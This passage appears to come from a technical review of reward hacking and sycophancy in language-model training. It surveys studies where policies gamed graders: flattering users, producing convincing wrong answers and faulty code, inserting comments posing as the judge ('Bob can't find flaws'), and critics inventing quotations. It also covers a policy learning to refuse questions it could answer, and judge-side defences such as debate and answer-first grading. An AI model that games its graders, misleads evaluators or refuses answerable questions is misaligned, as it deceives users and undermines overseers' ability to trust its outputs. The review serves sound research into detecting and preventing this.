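This figure depends only on how often users are right. It is zero when they are right half the time and negative when they are usually wrong.

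Now suppose training continues until the policy always agrees with the user. The pass rate rises from 62% to 100%, and accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, so even a check against the correct answers would show an improvement. But on the 20 questions where the user is wrong, accuracy falls from 70% to zero. A developer would notice that drop only by scoring those questions separately.

A response that agrees with the user would still earn the reward if the correct answer changed and the user's opinion didn't, but it would lose the reward if the user's opinion changed. The exploit therefore works whatever the correct answer is, although the policy's output varies with the user's opinion.

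### Do people prefer agreement?

Real graders reward other qualities besides agreement. The best-known early attempt to separate agreement from these qualities is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The paper begins by showing that five assistants of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, were all sycophantic. The assistants praised a poem or argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

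Sharma and colleagues tested whether human feedback encourages this, using 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from these features. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

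Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response people preferred, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points. People therefore gave some weight to both agreement and truth, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates valid claims from invalid ones, using a language model to label how valid each user's claim was and how strongly each response endorsed it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable response minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

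| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is for claims that deserve agreement. Chatbot Arena voters are a clear exception, since they favored agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims. The Community Alignment annotators, recruited in five countries for a study of differing values, showed almost no preference either way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement in general earns reward. This happens in the example above, where users are right 80% of the time.

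### Optimization can increase or reduce sycophancy

Sharma and colleagues also tested the effect of optimizing a policy for such preferences, using the reward model from Claude 2's training. Best-of-n sampling with up to 32 responses reduced two forms of sycophancy: adopting the user's suggested answer and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model came to repeat such mistakes about poems more often, and its feedback on users' arguments became more biased. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began.

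They then gave the reward model 266 common misconceptions, each stated by a user. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic reply, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the correction came without any explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually won, though on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won 45% of the time.

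Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer a theory that could account for these mixed results. Consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the chance that the starting policy agrees. Under weak optimization of strength β, the chance of agreement changes by approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

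Training increases agreement on a prompt if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections, and reduces it if corrections score higher. If the starting policy almost never agrees, its probability of agreeing, p, is close to zero, so p(1 − p) is too, and training has little agreement to amplify. Under stronger optimization, the result depends more on the highest-scoring responses, so a few very persuasive sycophantic ones can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average.

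For each of many prompts in which the user states a false belief, Shapira and colleagues collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored the responses with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling produced more agreement as n grew, and on the others it produced less. An average over all prompts could therefore hide a large increase on some of them.

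They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief, and prove that this is the smallest correction that prevents an increase in sycophancy. But applying the penalty requires knowing which beliefs are false, since penalizing all agreement would also lower the reward for confirming correct beliefs. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement, which the policy could learn to exploit.

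### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous".

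The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. The explanation is plausible, though, because the person rating an answer is the one whose belief it flatters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such feedback produces more sycophantic rewards than feedback from independent raters, since a rater who shares the mistake tends to prefer the answer that repeats it.

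The usual checks didn't catch the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval. That approval had much the same weakness as the new reward, because it also came from the people the model was agreeing with.

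### How much comes from the reward?

Recent work finds that much of sycophancy appears before preference training, which is usually blamed for it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open model families, using three benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its later score. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points.

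OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose 11.7 points during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, one of the largest increases, even though this stage doesn't use human preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may still have had an indirect effect, because other preference-trained models wrote much of the example text for supervised fine-tuning.

The results also depend on what counts as sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions, with some prompts claiming that a wrong option was correct. All the base models, which had been trained only to predict text, were already influenced by such claims, and more so when the claims came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Being influenced by a professor isn't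 necessarily a fault, since an expert's opinion is evidence.

When faced with a bare objection such as "I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training gave in more often than its base model. Yang and colleagues found that base models often gave in too, but the rebuttals in that study included arguments and citations, which may explain the difference. When the objection named another option, most of the further-trained models in Yao and colleagues' tests abandoned firmly held answers nearly as often as weakly held ones. If the models had been treating the objection as evidence, they should have kept firmly held answers more often.

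An LLM judge can also reward agreement without human preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against judges whose rubrics either emphasized or suppressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the policies trained on the emphasized versions agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to favor sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The result doesn't show how common such preferences are, and the same is true of the biases planted in rubric judges.

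### A policy that is indifferent to the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this idea into a measure of how far a model's statements depart from its own beliefs. For each statement, let p be the probability the model gives to its being true, and let y be 1 if the model claims it is true and 0 if it claims it is false. The Bullshit Index is

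BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

r(p, y) = (mean p when y = 1 − mean p when y = 0)/σ_p × √(q(1 − q))

where σ_p is the standard deviation of p and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true. An index near 0 means that claims closely follow beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they are almost unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0, so Liang and colleagues use the sign of r to distinguish lying from sincerity.

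The main experiment simulated a shop. A user wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the price, while the assistant might know whether the product had the feature. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that it did, before and after RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
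|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The association between the assistant's information and its claims, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The claims still depended on the facts, though much less than before.

The index is harder to interpret than these percentages. Liang and colleagues take p from the probability of the first token when the model answers a multiple-choice question. They acknowledge the view that AI systems have no beliefs in any meaningful sense, and call this probability an "effective belief". But the probability also predicts what the model will say. Yao and colleagues found that the most probable letter matched the letter the model then wrote at least 98.5% of the time, except in two base models. The index may therefore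 compare the model's answers to two differently worded questions, rather than its answer with an underlying belief.

Further training also tends to make a model's probabilities more extreme, so the same probability may indicate different degrees of belief before and after RLHF. A user's opinion in the prompt shifts the probabilities too, so a "belief" measured with that prompt may already be sycophantic.

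The index can also rise just because a model makes more positive claims. Suppose it gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true, the index is 0.05. If it claims that the first three are true, the index is 0.27, even though those are still the statements it rates most probable. Cramér's V and the percentages in the table don't rely on probabilities, so they are better evidence that RLHF weakened the link between facts and claims.

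These measures all describe the policy, while discrimination describes the grader. The policy that always answers "C" is indifferent to the truth even if the answer key is accurate. A policy that sincerely repeats a common misconception is not indifferent, but a grader that shares the misconception will accept its error. The simulated shop probably had both an indifferent policy and a grader that couldn't discriminate. Users couldn't check the feature, so their immediate satisfaction could depend on what the assistant claimed but not on whether the claim was true.

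### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. One task was QuALITY, in which the policy reads a long passage, chooses between two answers and argues for its choice. The policy trained against either a reward model built for this task or a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a set of programming problems called APPS, the reward came from the two easiest tests for each problem rather than from a learned grader. These stood in for the simple tests that people write.

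The researchers then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 programming students for the programming task. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The false-positive rates in the table cover only the questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| | QuALITY, task reward model | QuALITY, general reward model | APPS |
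|---|---|---|---|
| Change in evaluators' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Evaluators' false-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so the extra approval didn't reflect better answers. With the task reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the policies improved and their errors misled people far less often.

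*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* presents its result as a product of standard training practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that neither reward model for QuALITY, a reading-comprehension task, saw the passage. The policy saw only about the first 480 tokens of passages that averaged 5,000. According to GPT-4o, this left too little information to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. When the researchers reran the training with the general reward model, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time and wrote an argument for it.

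Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They conclude that reward hacking had already disappeared without the passage, because they define it as rising reward with falling accuracy. Under the looser definition, rising reward with flat accuracy would still count.

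In a reply published with the critique's LessWrong version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say that many training frameworks shorten long texts, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. But their paper had not mentioned this choice, and a policy that can't see the relevant text has little chance to learn the right answer.

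The critique casts more doubt on what caused the effect than on the human measurements. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with people, and they retrained a policy in only one of the three settings. The evaluators in the original study had the passages, and the trained policies' wrong answers still fooled them more often. It remains unproven that ordinary RLHF produces such answers when both the grader and the policy have the information they need.

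This criticism applies less to the programming result. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

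## Why do judges accept fluent wrong answers, and what makes them reject more?

Judges accept many fluent wrong answers because they grade the solution they are given without working out the answer themselves, even when they could. They reject more when they must first write down their own answer, and often when a second model argues against the solution. These wrong answers look right, like the arguments that misled human readers in Wen and colleagues' study, so they can pass without an odd string, a favored layout or flattery.

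### Self-play with no answer key

The clearest example comes from Zhou. In each round, a Qwen3 model answered 128 GSM8K questions four times each, then graded its own answers without a reference answer. Zhou paired an answer the model had accepted with one it had rejected for the same question, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model, to make the accepted answer more likely. After two rounds with the 4-billion-parameter model, the pass rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, as described earlier, while accuracy stayed near 0.20.

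The same model both answered and graded, so training might have made its grading laxer. Zhou ruled this out by using a frozen copy of the original model to grade answers from before and after training. The answers had become more convincing to this frozen grader, whose false-positive rate on a subset of 128 questions rose from 0.65 to 0.89 with the 4B model and from 0.44 to 0.93 with the 8B model.

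A control run shows that the judge's reward widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy. Zhou kept the algorithm and data the same but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap stayed flat. With the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy didn't change.

It is less clear what makes the errors convincing. The accepted wrong answers became shorter, which Zhou takes as evidence against a surface trick, but leaving out steps can also hide a mistake. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, hacking appeared in three of five runs. In those runs the answers became longer, and the share cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%.

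### Do other judges catch the errors?

Zhou had other judges grade the same 4B model's answers from before and after training. In the table, each true-positive rate is the sum of the other two figures.

| Judge | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 0.651 → 0.906 | 0.964 → 0.965 | 0.313 → 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 → 0.833 | 0.945 → 0.935 | 0.360 → 0.102 |
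| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 → 0.766 | 0.946 → 0.931 | 0.377 → 0.165 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 → 0.918 | 0.971 → 0.969 | 0.207 → 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.568 | 0.750 → 0.650 | 0.270 → 0.082 |
| Panel: Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 0.438 → 0.552 | 0.749 → 0.638 | 0.311 → 0.086 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, including judges from other model families. But Llama and the panel also accepted fewer correct answers, which accounts for about half of their decline in telling correct answers from wrong ones. Wrong answers becoming more persuasive can't explain that half.

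The panel failed mostly because each judge was easy to fool on its own. Zhou attributes the failure to a blind spot that the judges share, but if their errors had been independent, the panel would still have accepted 0.906 × 0.918 × 0.568 = 47% of wrong answers, compared with the actual 55%. Shared errors mattered more on programming problems, where the three judges unanimously accepted 16% of wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate that independence predicts. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar finding that nine frontier judges provide about as much information as two independent votes.

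Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%, and accuracy didn't change. It also raised the false-positive rate of a Qwen3-14B judge that wasn't used in the reward, from 56% to 85%.

Zhou offers a proof that no voting rule can solve this. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, and an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection. Then the panel as a whole is also more likely to accept plausible answers. Training makes wrong answers more plausible, so the panel becomes more likely to accept them. The proof assumes that only plausibility links the judges' verdicts, so it wouldn't cover a panel in which one member ran the program or solved the problem independently.

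These results seem to conflict with *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models check other families' solutions more effectively than their own. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. However, no model in that study had trained against a judge. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a judge can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones a particular model tends to make. A judge from another family may therefore be a better starting choice, but developers need to retest it on the policy's errors as training changes them.

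### Accuracy limits the gap

The limit mentioned earlier, that the pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, follows from the pass-rate formula. With a for accuracy,

pass rate − a = (1 − a) × FPR − a × (1 − TPR) ≤ 1 − a

The inequality holds because FPR can't exceed 1 and the second term can only reduce the gap. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but no experiment could violate it, because it follows from the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 100%. A version that uses accuracy before training could be violated, since training might lower accuracy. The useful thing to measure is how close the gap comes to the bound.

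| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM-Plus, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
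| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not given |

The large gaps depend on suppressing the policy's reasoning, which limited it to a final answer and a short trace. The same 4B model solves 93% of these questions when allowed to reason. With reasoning, the gap shrank to 8.6 points on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the judge approved fewer answers than were correct.

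The gap can be small even when the judge is bad at spotting errors. On GSM-Plus, the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers, but the gap was small because there were few wrong answers.

Low accuracy can also occur naturally. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B reason normally and write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then choose the program it rated best. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 16, the gap between its approval and the results of hidden tests grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the same programs, the gap depended heavily on the wording of its instructions, at −11 points under a strict prompt and +72 under a lenient one.

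### A judge that answers first

The judge in the main experiment could solve 93% of the questions but accepted 91% of the wrong answers after training. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between answering and judging in 11 judges. On MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, every judge overestimated the share of correct answers, by 11 to 22 percentage points. Answering a question correctly was also only weakly linked to judging someone else's answer to it correctly. The correlation, adjusted for whether the judged answer was right, was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 comparisons. It exceeded 0.5 in 22 of them when the researchers gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, so ordinary judging had left much of the judges' knowledge unused.

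When Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject when uncertain, the judge's false-positive rate was still 0.719. Making the judge write "My answer:" and commit to an answer before comparing lowered the rate to 0.012, even though the policy's solution was still in the prompt. Hiding the solution until the judge had answered worked equally well, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

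There is a simple reason for the low rate. Suppose the judge accepts a response only when its own answer matches. If the response is wrong, a match means that the judge has made the same mistake, so

FPR = P(judge's answer matches | response wrong) ≤ P(judge's answer wrong | response wrong)

A judge that gets 7% of these questions wrong can therefore accept at most 7% of the wrong responses.

Zhou states this result for a judge whose answer is independent of the response. The inequality holds without independence, but the limit may then be too high to be useful. A judge that copied every response would be wrong whenever the response was wrong, so the limit would be 100%. If the judge's answer is independent of the response, a tester can measure the judge's error rate with the response hidden and use that rate as the limit.

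The error rate must also come from questions that the policy gets wrong, which are often harder than average. This matters much more when the policy is accurate. It makes little difference in Zhou's main experiment, where the policy was wrong about 80% of the time, so a judge with a 7% error rate overall could be wrong on at most 9% of the questions the policy got wrong.

The actual false-positive rate can be well below the limit, because two models can make different mistakes. How often they make the same mistake depends on the task. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models agreed more often. Open mathematics questions have more possible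 wrong answers, which may help explain why Zhou measured a false-positive rate of 1.2% when the limit was 7%.

Zhou argues that the response must have swayed the judge told to solve the problem itself, because that judge's false-positive rate was 71.9%, far above 7%. That follows only if the judge solved the problem and compared answers. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens and had to give its score before its explanation. If this judge had the same restrictions, it may not have solved the problem at all. Some of the improvement from answering first could then come from working through the problem before giving a verdict.

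Zhou also used the judge's hidden-response verdicts as the training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented hacking, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat. The training may have been too short to show a gain, since even rewarding with the answer key had added only 3 points.

Answering the problem first helps only if the judge can solve it. On the programming problems, answering first reduced the gap with the 8B judge from 38 to 23 points but increased it with the 1.7B judge from 59 to 64. Lin and colleagues found that, on MMLU Pro, judging an answer against the model's own beat ordinary judging only for models that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. They warn that this threshold will vary between datasets.

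Judges that rely on their own answers also tend to underrate policies that are better than they are. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, by accepting mistakes the judges also made. They underrated more accurate models because they gave no credit for correct answers that differed from their own. During training, this would penalize a policy for being right where the judge is wrong.

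### Training with an opponent

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a remedy meant for policies that become more capable than their judge. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out, AIME-like problems. The policy started slightly below this level and soon passed it.

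In the baseline, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward, r, was the share of favorable votes. In debate training, the policy also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The solver earned r and the critic earned 1 − r. The debate is used only in training, to produce a better reward, so the trained policy answers without a critic.

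| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| True labels | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true labels. Without debate, the reward kept rising after accuracy peaked and began to fall, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the truth (measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient). With debate, the correlation lasted much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the two extra points, because a developer without true labels can't tell when to stop training.

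The comparison is imperfect because the debate result pools four runs with different word limits and prompts, while the baseline has three runs and the true-label result only one. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solving problems. The solver therefore changed more slowly, which may have delayed hacking but doesn't readily explain the higher peak.

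Besides plausible mathematics, the baseline policy used comments posing as the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a pile one at a time, and a secretary types whichever is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The policy assumed that the secretary would type letter 9 first after lunch and answered 2⁷ = 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may also have typed letter 9 before lunch or may type it later in the afternoon. The solution included the remarks "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic's name) and "Easy win", and the judge called its reasoning sound.

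This judge had room to reason, and its visible responses were about 3,000 words long early in the baseline runs before shrinking to 500. Yet it often just repeated the policy's steps. Extra reasoning alone evidently doesn't stop a judge from following a wrong solution, which supports Zhou's case for making the judge answer first.

A critic can point the judge to the step that fails. In one debate, the solver assumed that a condition on a cubic's derivative guaranteed the three positive roots the problem required. The critic objected that the cubic had only one real root at the claimed minimum, and the judge rejected the answer.

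But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate, apparently because the judge favored long arguments. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in such runs. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, enforced by a penalty, kept the debates balanced. Even then, the critic used bold text and capitals, and late in training it rarely conceded, although its usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. A strict limit can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

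Kenton and colleagues also found that the gap between rewards on training problems and held-out problems stayed smaller when the rewards came from a judge than when they came from true labels. They suggest that the judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If they are right, a policy that has learned to persuade the judge on some problems can also persuade it on others. This is indirect evidence that many of the exploits don't depend much on the question.

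Another test weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline policy hacked this judge very quickly. Debate helped, and adding a rebuttal from the solver brought accuracy nearly up to that of ordinary debate with the full judge. The critic often invented quotations from the solution, which easily swayed the judge when there was no rebuttal.

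Simpler changes didn't help. Policies hacked the judge faster when it had to choose the better of two solutions. Breaking solutions into short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline worse. A critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver didn't improve on the baseline either.

Even without any training, critics can help some judges reject wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of stronger solvers and weaker judges on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, debate lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points compared with hearing only the solver's defense, while the judge rejected about as many correct answers. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended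 to repeat the critic's claims instead of checking them. Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these tests.

### Solving the problem or refereeing the debate

Answering first guarantees a limit on the judge's false-positive rate, but that limit can be loose when the policy is stronger than the judge. Kenton and colleagues' judge solved about 67% of the problems, while the debate-trained policy reached about 75%. Suppose the judge solves 80% of the problems that the policy gets right. It then solves only about 27% of those the policy gets wrong, since 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.27 ≈ 0.67. The limit on its false-positive rate would therefore be 73%, not the 33% implied by its average accuracy. The actual rate would probably be lower, because the two models wouldn't always make the same mistake. The judge would also reject a fifth of the policy's correct answers.

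In principle, debate makes judging easier, since checking one disputed step can be easier than solving the whole problem. Kenton and colleagues note that their task removed some of this advantage, because a solution with a flawed step can still reach the right answer. The judge may therefore have to solve the problem anyway to decide whether the final answer is correct.

Debate also works only if neither side can win by persuasion alone. Without an answer key, a critic that wins nearly every time is easy to notice, but a milder imbalance is harder to notice. Kenton and colleagues had true labels to measure how well each version worked. Developers would most need debate on tasks without such labels, where a persuasive false objection may be even harder for a judge to recognize.

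Answering first is difficult to apply to those tasks because two essays can both be good without matching, so the judge's own essay can't serve as an answer key. Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit to a rubric or a set of tests before reading the response, but hasn't tried this.

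## Which exploits depend on the question or on the correct answer?

Many exploits depend on the question, and some also depend on the correct answer. A policy can memorize one wrong answer that the judge accepts, stop answering a kind of question because the judge rejects right answers to it, or earn full credit for doing half of what a rubric requires. Only the last of these would stop earning reward if a different answer were correct.

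Testing a trained policy on new questions helps show what an exploit depends on. A trick that uses nothing from the question should still work, while a memorized answer should be useless.

### Which learned errors carry over to new questions?

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, did this in 814 GRPO runs. Their main policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Most runs trained on 750 questions and tested on about 750 others.

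A judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones. The policies had mostly learned which wrong answer to give to each training question.

The result was the same with an artificial grader whose errors had no pattern to learn. The grader used a fixed scrambling rule to turn each question and wrong answer into a number, and accepted the answer if the number fell in a range covering 35% of cases. After the policies were trained, it accepted 83 to 85% of their wrong answers to training questions, but only 35 to 36% of those to new questions, which is the chance rate. The memorized answers depended on the question but not on the correct answer, which the scrambling rule did not use.

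The form of an answer transfers to new questions much better. When the grader accepted most wrong answers of at least five words, policies gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. In an extreme case, a smaller policy trained without a KL penalty gave the same invented sentence to 590 of 718 new questions.

Yue and Vance put these effects on one scale by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions.

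| What the grader did | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers by the scrambling rule | 1% |
| Rejected right answers to a random half of each question type | 4% |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges rejected | 9% |
| Accepted wrong answers that all the judges accepted | 26% |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejected most right answers to certain question types | 77–87% |

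The 26% figure shows that some wrong answers do have a detectable effect. Yue and Vance attribute half to two thirds of this shared effect to the form of the answer and the type of question.

A form of answer learned from one grader can also raise scores from another. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted preferences in a judge and found that a policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark graded by a language model, the policy trained with the bonus scored 10.5 and the other scored 8.5. They suspect that the benchmark's judge also gave higher scores for the same pattern.

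Correct feedback hardly carried over to new questions in Yue and Vance's runs either. They compared graders that had the correct answers with one that rewarded a policy for repeating its own most common answer from before training. The graders with the correct answers added only about one corrected answer in a hundred on new questions. Factual recall may be a special case, since learning one capital doesn't help with another, while practice on one mathematics problem can help with the next.

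### How twelve verdicts removed a category

At their usual threshold, the judges accepted too many answers to teach a policy when to abstain, so Yue and Vance raised it. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained policy's answers. At this setting, the Qwen3.5-9B judge required a probability of correctness above 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, an answer it had given a probability of 0.96.

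These rejections were especially common for questions about the capitals of states that no longer exist. Llama answered twelve such training questions correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of the answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, although none of the questions about them had appeared in training. It still answered almost every question about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital in 94% of the cases where it had refused.

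A refusal earns half a point whatever the capital is, where the right answer would earn nothing. The policy only has to recognize the type of question to earn it. This isn't an exploit in the usual sense, because the grader's mistake was to reject right answers rather than accept wrong ones.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance replaced a judge with a copy of its verdicts on the training questions and changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers. They did this with a strict judge and with one lenient enough to accept as many answers as the answer key does. The table shows how many known former-state capitals Llama then refused.

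| Source of the copied verdicts | Verdicts on the twelve answers | Average refused | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | All accepted | 5% | 0–13% |
| Lenient judge | All rejected | 90% | 79–100% |
| Strict judge | All accepted | 31% | 9–54% |
| Strict judge | Four rejected | 85% | 79–91% |
| Strict judge | All rejected | 97% | 95–98% |

There were only two or three runs per row, but the effect is far larger than the variation between runs. Strictness explains part of the loss. When an answer key rejected right answers at random, often enough to produce as much abstention as the strict judges did, Llama refused 50% of the former-state capitals. At the lenient setting, Llama lost only 4 to 5% of the category with random rejections, compared with an average of 42% and 38% with two of the four real judges, and 3% and 7% with the other two. Leniency therefore protects the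 category with only some judges.

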